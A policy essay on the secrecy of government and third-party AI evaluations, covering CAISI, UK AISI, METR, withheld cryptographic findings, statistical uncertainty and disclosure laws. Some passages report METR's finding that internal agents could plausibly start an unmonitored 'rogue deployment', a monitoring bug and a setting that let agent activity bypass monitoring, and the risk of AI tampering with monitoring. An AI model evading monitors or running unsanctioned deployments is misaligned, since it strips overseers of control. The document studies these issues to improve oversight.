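If Anthropic did pause in October, it still published the lattice results at the end of November. The company may have found them before the pause, or the pause may have allowed some kinds of research. Either way, officials and Anthropic seem to have made a sensible distinction between an impractical attack on future standards and a weakness in the systems people use now.

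The NSA may soon seek more control over these decisions. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* cites a Reuters report that the agency was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, and limits on how commercial users could search for weaknesses with AI. The agency would also get a first look at significant findings. Clearances could bring more company staff under formal secrecy rules and make their silence less voluntary. Limits on commercial users could also prevent outside researchers from looking for the same flaws or checking whether a company's reassurances were right.

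### The case for secrecy and its limits

Withholding the method was clearly right. Organisations can start replacing old cryptography without seeing an attack on it, and publishing the details would have helped attackers long before most organisations had finished. The British timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, so the remaining risk is mostly in systems that are slower to change.

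It's harder to decide whether the companies should have named the algorithms. Naming them would help organisations choose what to replace first, but it would also help a well-funded rival, possibly with capable AI models of its own, choose a target. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that, despite the official silence, experts began to infer candidates from the algorithms that the NSA singled out in its guidance, and that some passed on what they said they had heard privately. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. Reassurances like that narrow the list of possible targets for both defenders and attackers.

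NIST sets the standards that civilian organisations follow, so it could have reduced the guesswork. In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and told organisations to speed up their transition, but it didn't name any algorithms. Soghoian argued that the statement appeared to cover only the published lattice research, not the private discoveries. He added that many independent cryptographers were saying little, and that those who knew more were apparently sworn to secrecy. This left the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, as the most useful source of technical information.

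The strongest reason to keep even the existence of a weakness secret is to give officials time to prepare advice before they alarm everyone. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that when a warning came with little explanation in December, cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Officials and companies coordinated their statements on December 5 to avoid a repeat.

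But waiting is also risky. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. Replacing the cryptography next year won't protect a message that someone copied this year, so each month of silence may add to the data at risk. How much harm the delay did depends on facts that remain secret, especially when the companies confirmed the weaknesses and what resources the attacks would require.

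Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, agrees that disclosure calls for care but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people trust modern cryptography largely because researchers have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

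Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her second point. A foreign laboratory with similar models could probably find them too, and a pause in the United States would mainly stop the researchers who were reporting their findings to defenders. The best reply is the NSA's concern about theft. A pause would limit how much new work could be stolen, and by VandeHei's account the companies largely police their own security. A short pause while they improve that security is therefore easier to defend than an indefinite one.

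In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's argument against slowing research. The statement doesn't mention a pause, but if Reuters' sources were right, both companies had already paused their own cryptography research.

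## What researchers, policymakers and the public lose

Anthropic and OpenAI had a clear reason for hiding the details of their cryptographic findings. In several of the other cases, testers or officials withheld more information and gave less explanation for doing so.

| Case | Published | Withheld | Stated reason | Who could still check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's own reports | Scores, intervals, analysis code and conclusions | Some tasks; developers' confidential evidence | Keeping tasks out of training data; developers' secrets | Anyone can recalculate the scores; only METR and the developer can see the redacted evidence |
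| Outside tests in system cards | Anything from several paragraphs to a bare mention | Full reports and often the tester's name | Usually none | The tester and the developer |
| UK AISI | Named results in 2026; anonymous trends in 2025 | Main chemistry and biology questions; high-risk methods; some model names | Misuse, manipulation of tests, proprietary and security information | Other testers with similar access |
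| CAISI | Six reports on particular models | Most of more than 40 evaluations | None given officially | Officials; for open-weight models, anyone with the hardware |
| Process under Executive Order 14409 | No results or rules | Tasks, threshold, results and framework | National security, internal advice, business secrets | Officials with clearance, and whoever they choose to tell |
| Nuclear filter | 96% accuracy and the general approach | The weapons knowledge behind it | Nuclear secrecy law | The nuclear agency and, in part, Anthropic |
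| Weaknesses in current cryptography | That they exist | Algorithms, methods and cost | Attackers could use them | The companies and the governments they told |

Anyone with enough money can repeat most of a test of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether or not CAISI publishes anything more about it. But outsiders can't test an unreleased American model, or a version without safeguards, so if the tester doesn't publish its results, nobody else can provide them. The June halt therefore deprives the public of little information about Chinese models and potentially much more about American ones, although CAISI had published very little about American models since 2024.

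Testing keeps some of its benefits when it is done in secret. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can offer a developer confirmation of its safety claims, independent methods and extra expertise. A virologist can improve a company's biology tests just as well in private, but private confirmation of a safety claim reassures only the people who receive it.

### What researchers can't calculate

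Suppose a tester gives a model 30 hacking tasks and the model solves 12, or 40%. The tester considers 50% the threshold for concern and announces only that the model is "below the 50% threshold".

That announcement sounds more certain than it should. A Wilson interval, a standard measure of uncertainty for a success rate, shows why:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 successes in 30 tasks, the interval runs from about 25% to 58%, so the model's true rate could easily be above the threshold. A model that could solve half of such tasks would score 12 or lower about 18% of the time. The tester would have needed about 100 tasks to show that a model scoring 40% was clearly below the threshold.

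Now suppose a second tester gives the same model 30 similar tasks and it solves 18, or 60%. If the testers publish only their verdicts, one will place the model below the threshold and the other above it, and readers may assume that one tester made a mistake. If they also publish their counts, readers can see that chance could explain the difference, because a gap this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model's true success rate were the same in both tests. Readers can also combine the results to get 30 out of 60, or 50%, with an interval of about 38% to 62%. This best estimate is exactly at the threshold, and 60 tasks are too few to tell which side the model is on.

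Combining the results makes sense only if both testers elicited the model's abilities in the same way. If the second tester gave the model ten times as many tokens, the two scores would describe different conditions, and their average wouldn't describe the model's performance under either. In this example, the software work that raised one model's cyber score in UK AISI's tests would account for about half the gap. The testers would also need to use the same model version, allow the same number of attempts, and treat cheating the same way. If both used the same 30 tasks, the second test would add little information about how the model handles other tasks, so an interval calculated as if there were 60 separate tasks would be too narrow.

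Trends are harder still to reconstruct from scattered announcements, because doing so requires comparable scores for many models over time. Even published trends can change quickly, as UK AISI's cyber estimate did between November 2025 and February 2026. CAISI could have produced a trend too, because its statistical method puts every model on one scale, but it published American models' scores only to compare them with Chinese models.

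Researchers also learn from comparing different testers' results. METR lists a January 2025 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The American and British institutes had published joint results on both models in the previous two months or so. For a short time, anyone could compare a nonprofit's tests of leading American models with the government's. Since then, such comparisons have mostly been limited to Chinese models such as DeepSeek-R1, on which METR and CAISI both published results.

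A second tester can also use published data in ways the first didn't plan, as UK AISI did when it compared METR's software trend with its own cyber trend.

Work on methods has suffered less. CAISI has continued to publish guidance, and NIST lists a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit. But it's hard to judge a testing method without seeing it applied to real models. Brundage and colleagues describe common problems with AI benchmarks, including poor quality, test questions that leaked into training data, and tests that don't measure what they are supposed to. Outsiders usually find these problems by working through published results. For example, they could question how CAISI weighted its DeepSeek benchmarks, because CAISI published the individual scores.

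### Policymakers with and without access

Officials who receive private results lose little when public reports stop. CAISI was expected to keep sharing its findings within government, and NIST lists an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, for CAISI to support AI evaluation. The public was never the main audience for government testing. The AI Security Institute described its mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems".

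But officials don't necessarily use what they receive. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June and when it delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. Transformer concludes that these tests had little effect on the decision, which it attributes mostly to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers and several business leaders. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

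Publication gives a weak agency another way to be heard, because legislators and journalists can ask why officials ignored a finding. It is less clear whether this works in practice. Transformer considers UK AISI more influential within its own government than CAISI is, and UK AISI publishes more. But by Transformer's count, UK AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which could explain its greater influence just as well.

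Legislators are in a worse position than officials. Senator Budd's office published a letter that shows how little a senator could find out. Budd relied on the Wall Street Journal for news of the halt. He also read Executive Order 14409 as letting the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, though the text is ambiguous on this point. Budd was writing to two of the officials the order tells the departments to consult, but he could rely only on the same text as everyone else.

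Legislators may keep some access to test results, because Congress can ask for classified briefings and the five senators who wrote in August offered to accept a classified annex. But legislators can't quote classified results in an open hearing or use them to persuade voters. When the House Science Committee voted on CAISI's future in June, the centre had published only one report on a model that year.

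A series of public reports also helps legislators notice when a later report leaves something out. Khanna could complain about the missing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda only because CAISI had included them in earlier reports. If an agency has never published results from a type of test, outsiders cannot tell when it stops running that test.

State governments probably lose more than Congress. Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, and state officials will have to decide whether the auditors are asking the right questions. Federal test results would help, but the executive order does not provide for sharing them with states. States therefore depend on system cards, UK AISI and nonprofit evaluators such as METR.

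Some allies get more information. Transformer reports that CAISI and UK AISI have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing, and Britain learned of the cryptographic weaknesses through classified channels. But the White House's reported request in September put Britain's early access to American models in doubt. Countries with weaker intelligence ties to Washington presumably learn less, even if they belong to the same international testing network.

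### What the public can no longer check

The Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026) compares AI testing with car safety testing. The US government crashes cars into walls, measures what happens to the dummies, publishes the data and sets national standards, so drivers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's claims.

The comparison with car crash ratings works best for overall scores of models already on sale. Publishing a detailed cyber test might help an attacker, which isn't a risk with crash ratings. The government also has a better case for confidentiality before a model's release.

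Outside tests have corrected or completed developers' accounts. CAISI disputed DeepSeek's claim about how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models, and UK AISI's post on Claude Mythos Preview included failed attempts that Anthropic's card had apparently left out. Neither company necessarily meant to mislead anyone, but companies choose which results to emphasise, and a second published account lets readers see what the first left out.

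Brundage and colleagues point to the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning about letting companies certify too much of their own work. They also expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, but an insurer can't do that based on a test it never hears about. They don't think transparency alone would solve the problem, because many details are legitimately confidential and most readers couldn't interpret them. The public mainly needs a conclusion from someone independent and enough evidence to judge whether it is reasonable.

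Secrecy also protects the government's decisions from scrutiny. The Brennan Center (2026) called the June restrictions on Anthropic's models chaotic and suggested they might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the administration was too strict with Anthropic, too lenient when it approved GPT-5.6, or right both times. They can't tell from METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol either, because it was mainly about loss of control, not cyberattack.

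Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in its lawsuit over the testing framework, told Marcus that secret criteria were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", as well as avoidable mistakes. No public evidence shows corruption in the government's testing decisions. Mistakes are easier to document, because the most open testers keep finding their own. METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, and UK AISI admitted giving a model an impossible task. Government testers working in secret presumably make mistakes at a similar rate, but fewer people can catch them.

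Some critics fear that officials might tone down CAISI's findings. Publication wouldn't prevent this, but it would make it riskier than changing an unpublished report, because other testers might get different results for the same model.

### Who has used published results

Researchers and forecasters used this evidence when it was available, so these losses matter more than they would if few people had used it. METR's time horizons influenced Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts and reportedly the International AI Safety Report. Budd cited both of CAISI's reports on DeepSeek models in his letter.

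There is much less evidence that published findings change policy. The Belfer Center researchers found that policymakers had taken up only about a fifth of the adverse findings, almost never with binding action. Laws such as the one in Illinois show that legislators value outside testing, but not that any particular published result persuaded them to act.

Publication by itself seems to have changed little policy so far, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the public loses little when a government stops publishing reports that policymakers rarely act on. The Belfer researchers, who compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, argued instead that AI lacks formal procedures for making companies respond to findings and for checking that they have. Such procedures would be much harder for outsiders to enforce if the findings were secret.

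### Does secrecy buy access?

Defenders of secrecy can argue that more openness would leave testers with less to report, because a developer might refuse to share an unreleased model with a tester that insists on publishing everything. Charnock and colleagues write that developers may be more willing to host a review if nothing about it will be made public, and less willing if it will lead to a detailed public report. This is plausible, but they offer it as a judgement and give no example of a developer that refused access because the tester wanted to publish.

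METR's practices are better evidence that testers accept limits on what they disclose in return for access. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR developed its confidentiality rules partly to protect the access developers give it. Under those rules, even the timing of a test on an unreleased model is shared only with the researchers directly involved.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is more open about the concessions. Each company could silently leave the project until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR writes that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

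Yet the same project is also the best evidence that more access doesn't have to mean less freedom to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies could not veto the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only to notify them. METR says the companies gave it both more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations.

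METR then published a conclusion that must have been unwelcome to the companies. It found that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR didn't think the agents could make such a deployment highly robust, but it expected this to become more plausible within months. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the access behind these findings unprecedented.

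The companies mainly kept control of the evidence, as Anthropic did again in October, so keeping evidence secret may well help secure access. Developers show far less sign of insisting on secrecy about the conclusions, which the American classified process also withholds.

Two things weaken METR's example. A company that expected a bad result could have left the project without readers knowing, so the four that stayed may have had the least to hide. The project has also run only once, and a company that accepted one uncomfortable report might refuse to take part in a second. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026, which should provide better evidence.

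The argument for promising confidentiality in return for access is weaker for the US government than for METR. As a nonprofit, METR has little to offer developers beyond credibility and expertise, and it can't make them cooperate. The government can order a company to restrict a model, as it did with Anthropic in June, so it has less need to make that promise, even if the testing is officially voluntary.

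Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI after the institute published embarrassing findings, but the White House's request makes it impossible to tell whether the publicity contributed to the institute's loss of access.

### Models without safeguards

Testers with security clearances may learn things that others can't, partly because developers give them models with safeguards removed, as they often did with CAISI. Brundage and colleagues found that, by the end of 2025, a small but growing number of projects with government institutes had also tried deeper access, including to models' reasoning and to internal documents.

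But testers don't need a clearance for any of this. Charnock and colleagues note that METR and SecureBio have tested model versions without the usual safeguards, and four companies showed METR their internal models' reasoning in early 2026. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't let them query the model involved or look directly at data from its infrastructure, but nobody has shown that a team with clearances would have got more access.

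Clearance matters most when the testers need secret knowledge, as they did for the nuclear filter. The NSA presumably knows hacking methods that no nonprofit knows. For these tests, a classified team can probably find things that an open one can't. Outsiders can only guess how much more it finds, because they have no published results to compare. The advantage doesn't extend to routine tests of software engineering or general science, which made up much of CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

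### Flaws fixed in private

Private testing does lead to fixes. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, it found a bug that left some calls between AI agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. METR also found that changing one software setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it bypassed the monitoring altogether. Publishing this second finding before Anthropic could fix the problem would have been reckless.

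These examples justify delayed publication more than permanent secrecy, since METR later described both flaws in public. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable also list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found fewer flaws, or the companies may have fixed the flaws it found without crediting it. Because of the secrecy, the public can't tell which, and CAISI can't easily show Congress what its work has achieved.

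Nobody knows whether developers fix more flaws when testers report them privately. The Belfer researchers studied only published findings, and there is no comparable study of private ones. In some cases a developer seems likely to cooperate more readily with a tester that doesn't embarrass it, and in others to put off an expensive repair because nobody outside is watching.

### How much the missing results would add

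Finally, much of the withheld work may be routine. Testers check minor updates, repeat old benchmarks and confirm expected results. The Belfer data allow a very rough guess at how much of it matters. The researchers found 1,120 findings in 449 reports, or about 2.5 per report, and 179 of them (16%) met their criteria for significant risk. If CAISI's 40 or so evaluations resembled those reports, they would contain about 100 findings, perhaps 16 of them significant.

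The real number could be much higher or lower. CAISI tests some unreleased models without safeguards, which should reveal more dangerous abilities than ordinary tests do, but some of its 40 evaluations may have been brief checks. Still, the calculation suggests that most of the missing findings would be of little interest individually, while a few could matter a great deal.

The dull results still have some value when combined with others. If the first tester in the earlier example hadn't published because 40% seemed unremarkable, readers would have seen only the 60% and concluded that the model was probably above the threshold. Models look more dangerous than they are when testers publish only alarming results, and safer than they are when testers publish only reassuring ones. A short record of every completed test would let readers correct for both biases.

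## Ways to publish part of a restricted evaluation

A record of completed tests would need only one line per test, giving the model, the date, the field tested and whether results will be published. A government tester could add the line when the developer releases the model, so the record wouldn't reveal unreleased products. Readers would learn that a result exists but not what it is. Four other arrangements could reveal more.

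| Arrangement | Checklist items that could become public | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scores public, tasks secret | All eight, with item 3 reduced to the number and type of tasks | The tester, unless a contract or secrecy rule gives someone else a veto |
| Publication after a delay or repair | All eight, but late | Whoever sets the deadline or confirms the repair |
| Public summary with a classified annex | Items 1, 7 and 8, and perhaps a rough version of item 5 | The official who classifies the annex |
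| Review by outsiders with security clearances | A second opinion on item 7 | The agency that grants the clearances |

### Scores without tasks

METR, CAISI and UK AISI already publish scores on tasks they keep private. The main weakness of this approach is that outsiders can't spot a faulty task. Suppose a model solves 20 of 50 secret tasks, but five are impossible, like the one UK AISI accidentally set. The published score would be 40%, although the model solved 44% of the solvable tasks.

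Testers can release retired tasks, which lets outsiders judge the quality of their work. Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, in which the tester records the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. For a secret test, the tester could publish a hash of the task files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The tester could later use the hash to prove that nobody had swapped tasks to change the score, but it would not show whether the tasks were good.

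*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) opens with car crash tests, the usual precedent for publishing scores. In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the legal minimum, and the government checks a sample. Separately, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes five-star ratings for buyers, based partly on driving new cars into a barrier at 35 miles per hour. The ratings show that a government can publish useful scores without approving every product.

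But a crash rating doesn't help anyone cause a crash. When a crash test is published, a carmaker still has to build a car that protects people in that kind of crash, but a developer can train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it much more capable. A car's frame also stays the same after the sale, while developers often change a model's tools and safeguards.

### Publishing later

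Delaying publication works best for flaws that somebody can fix. A tester could publish once the developer fixes the flaw or after a set period, say 90 days, whichever comes first. The time limit would stop a developer from keeping a result secret by leaving the flaw unfixed.

That rule is dangerous when no repair is possible, as with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In that case, the tester would have to keep the method secret even after publishing the score. There is also a case for longer delays. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* urges Congress to give defenders as much time as possible before information about a dangerous capability becomes public. It would have the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security collect the warnings.

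However, long delays make results much less useful. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about half in 90 days. An agency that can extend its own deadline without giving a reason could also keep results secret permanently.

### A public summary of a secret report

Brundage and colleagues propose giving different readers different versions of an audit. The company's board, senior executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and other government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, thoroughness and conclusions, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes about redactions.

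This could work well for trade secrets. It is harder to apply to classified material, because a private arbitrator can't overrule an official's decision to classify something. Officials might also put nearly everything in the annex. The government claimed it couldn't release any part of 60 pages about its testing framework, which suggests that a summary might contain very little.

Outsiders with security clearances could read the annex and state publicly whether it supports the summary. The panel that reviewed Anthropic's lattice attack did something similar without clearances when it studied the work privately for two weeks and then published its own assessment. But anyone could check its reasoning against the published proofs. With a secret annex, readers would have to trust the reviewers, even though the agency under review might choose them, withdraw their clearances or insist on approving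 their statement. The reviewers should have to publish a verdict every time, because if they could speak only when they agreed with the summary, readers would have to guess what their silence meant.

### One cyber test, two versions

The table below uses UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network to show how much these choices matter. The middle column follows the institute's post and adds three details the post left out: the exact version, the state of the safeguards, and who approved the text. The right-hand column covers a hypothetical classified test with the same result. In this scenario, officials consider a model dangerous if it can finish the attack at least half the time, and they publish one of three verdicts: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".

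| Checklist item | Scores public, tasks secret | Summary with a classified annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model version | Name and exact version | Name and exact version |
| 2. Access | Whether safeguards were active | In the annex |
| 3. Tasks and number | One 32-step network attack, ten attempts | "A simulated network attack" |
| 4. Elicitation | 100 million tokens per attempt, with performance still rising at the limit | In the annex |
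| 5. Scores with uncertainty | Finished 3 of 10 attempts (95% interval: 11% to 60%) | "Undetermined" |
| 6. Baseline | 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 | In the annex |
| 7. Tester's own conclusion | Can attack small, weakly defended systems once inside the network | "May pose a risk to some networks" |
| 8. Who could edit or block | Who approved the text | Who approved the text |

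The verdict is "undetermined" because the interval includes 50%. With only ten attempts, any result from two to eight successes would get the same verdict, so readers couldn't tell a model that usually failed from one that usually succeeded. They also couldn't tell that ten attempts were too few to settle the question.

The summary omits one detail that might help an attacker, namely that spending more on tokens would probably improve the results. But anyone with access to the model could discover that fairly easily, so the annex protects little here. It would protect much more if the test used unpatched flaws in real software.

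### How thorough was the audit?

A short public conclusion is more useful if readers know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Their cost estimates are very rough, and the dates they gave in January 2026 for the higher levels depend on investment.

| Level | Length and access | Estimated cost | Feasible | What the auditor could miss |
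|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote access to versions of one system and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, log samples and staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
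| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

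Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is less reassuring than it may sound, because an AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, an auditor might report that it had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

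The levels measure confidence in the conclusion, not safety, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. Companies might still advertise a level as if it were a safety rating. Even a sound conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks if the company adds a tool or relaxes a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions change.

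Cost is another obstacle. Forty audits at AAL-1 would cost $12 million to $24 million, more than CAISI gets in a year.

### Two proposals for independent assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director decides whether a model is covered. Mingyan Liu proposes separating the testers from the director by giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Universities or nonprofits typically run these centres. The full proposal is in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026).

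When a developer volunteered a model, the Department of War would assign it to a centre. The centre would test the model in a secure environment, keep complete logs, and send the department a classified report with one of the three verdicts above for each standard. The NSA director would make the final decision. Liu borrows this division of work from FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which independent assessors test a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk.

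Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations annually. Even the lowest first-year figure is three times CAISI's 2026 budget. Liu considered giving CAISI the work but doubted it had the staff to test enough models within 30 days, or that security agencies would hand such work to a public-facing body.

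The centres have the necessary clearances and don't depend on developers for money. But the Department of War, which includes the NSA, would assign their work, pay for it and receive the reports, so a centre might hesitate to criticise a test that the NSA had helped write. Liu acknowledges that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on the current process.

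The plan would improve the secret evidence without making any checklist item public. The main new public document would be NIST's criteria for trusted partners, written after a public consultation. Partners might have to show that they needed early access to protect critical infrastructure, could keep the model secure and would log its use. A developer could choose a partner it had commercial ties to, but not because of those ties. Publishing each verdict after the model's release would be a small addition to the plan and would at least tell the public which models had crossed the threshold.

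Garcia and Siegel Singh's clearinghouse addresses the separate problem of developers choosing their own auditors. An auditor that wants more work may go easy on a client even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Under their Federation of American Scientists proposal, a new federal body would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, using fees from developers that chose to take part. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies, so private auditors under government oversight would have to do more of the work.

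Assigning auditors neutrally should make their conclusions more credible, including the short ones that accompany a secret report. But because the fee is optional, a developer that expected to do badly in an audit could opt out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

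### California's law and the European code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires some publication. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

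| | SB 53, large developers | EU code, signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Must publish | A safety framework; for each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part | Summaries of the framework and model report, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Give officials in confidence | Regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and a detailed report on each model, including its evaluations |
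| May remove from the public version | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) draws the same broad contrast between California's public reports and the EU Act's disclosures to regulators. The public has a firmer right to a summary in California, while European officials receive more of the underlying evidence. The code also calls for developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

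SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also covers limited releases. Deployment includes giving a model to selected customers for their own use, but not giving it to someone mainly to evaluate it. A release like that of Claude Mythos Preview therefore appears to require a public report. The public learns least about models that stay inside the company, which outsiders also can't test. Developers send summaries of the risks from using these models internally to California's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, but the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will report on safety incidents once a year without naming companies, so readers will face the same problem as with UK AISI's unnamed models.

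A developer could comply with SB 53 without publishing the number of tasks, how it elicited the model's capabilities, or even the name of an outside tester. The law's best feature is its rule on redactions, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out. A developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

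Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objected that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might act only on fairly blatant violations. Other state laws have begun to address this. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the Illinois law sets rules for publishing its yearly audit results. In 2026 California also passed SB 813, which starts work on standards for auditors, and AB 1405, which bars anyone not on a state register from conducting AI audits.

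Congress could override some or all of this. A bipartisan House draft reported in June, from Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block dangerous models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). At the end of October, the Transparency Coalition still described state law as current and federal law as still to come.

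If Congress overrode SB 53 without its own publication rule, the public could lose the California summaries and get nothing in return.

### A duty for CAISI to publish

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The House Science Committee's bill would establish CAISI in law, but a permanent CAISI could still keep its results private. The effect of any duty to publish would depend heavily on its wording. For example, the phrase "as appropriate" in the president's AI Action Plan lets officials decide that publication isn't appropriate.

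A stronger clause could require CAISI to publish the model's name, the number of tasks, the overall score and its own conclusion within 90 days of the model's release. The Commerce Secretary could withhold any of these, but only by giving Congress a written reason and providing the missing information in a classified annex. CAISI would need agreements with developers that allowed it to publish these details. Some developers might then refuse to share their models voluntarily, so Congress might have to make the testing compulsory.

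Without waiting for Congress, the six companies that signed the September accord could give their auditors a contractual right to publish the conclusion, the level of assurance and a list of what the company removed.
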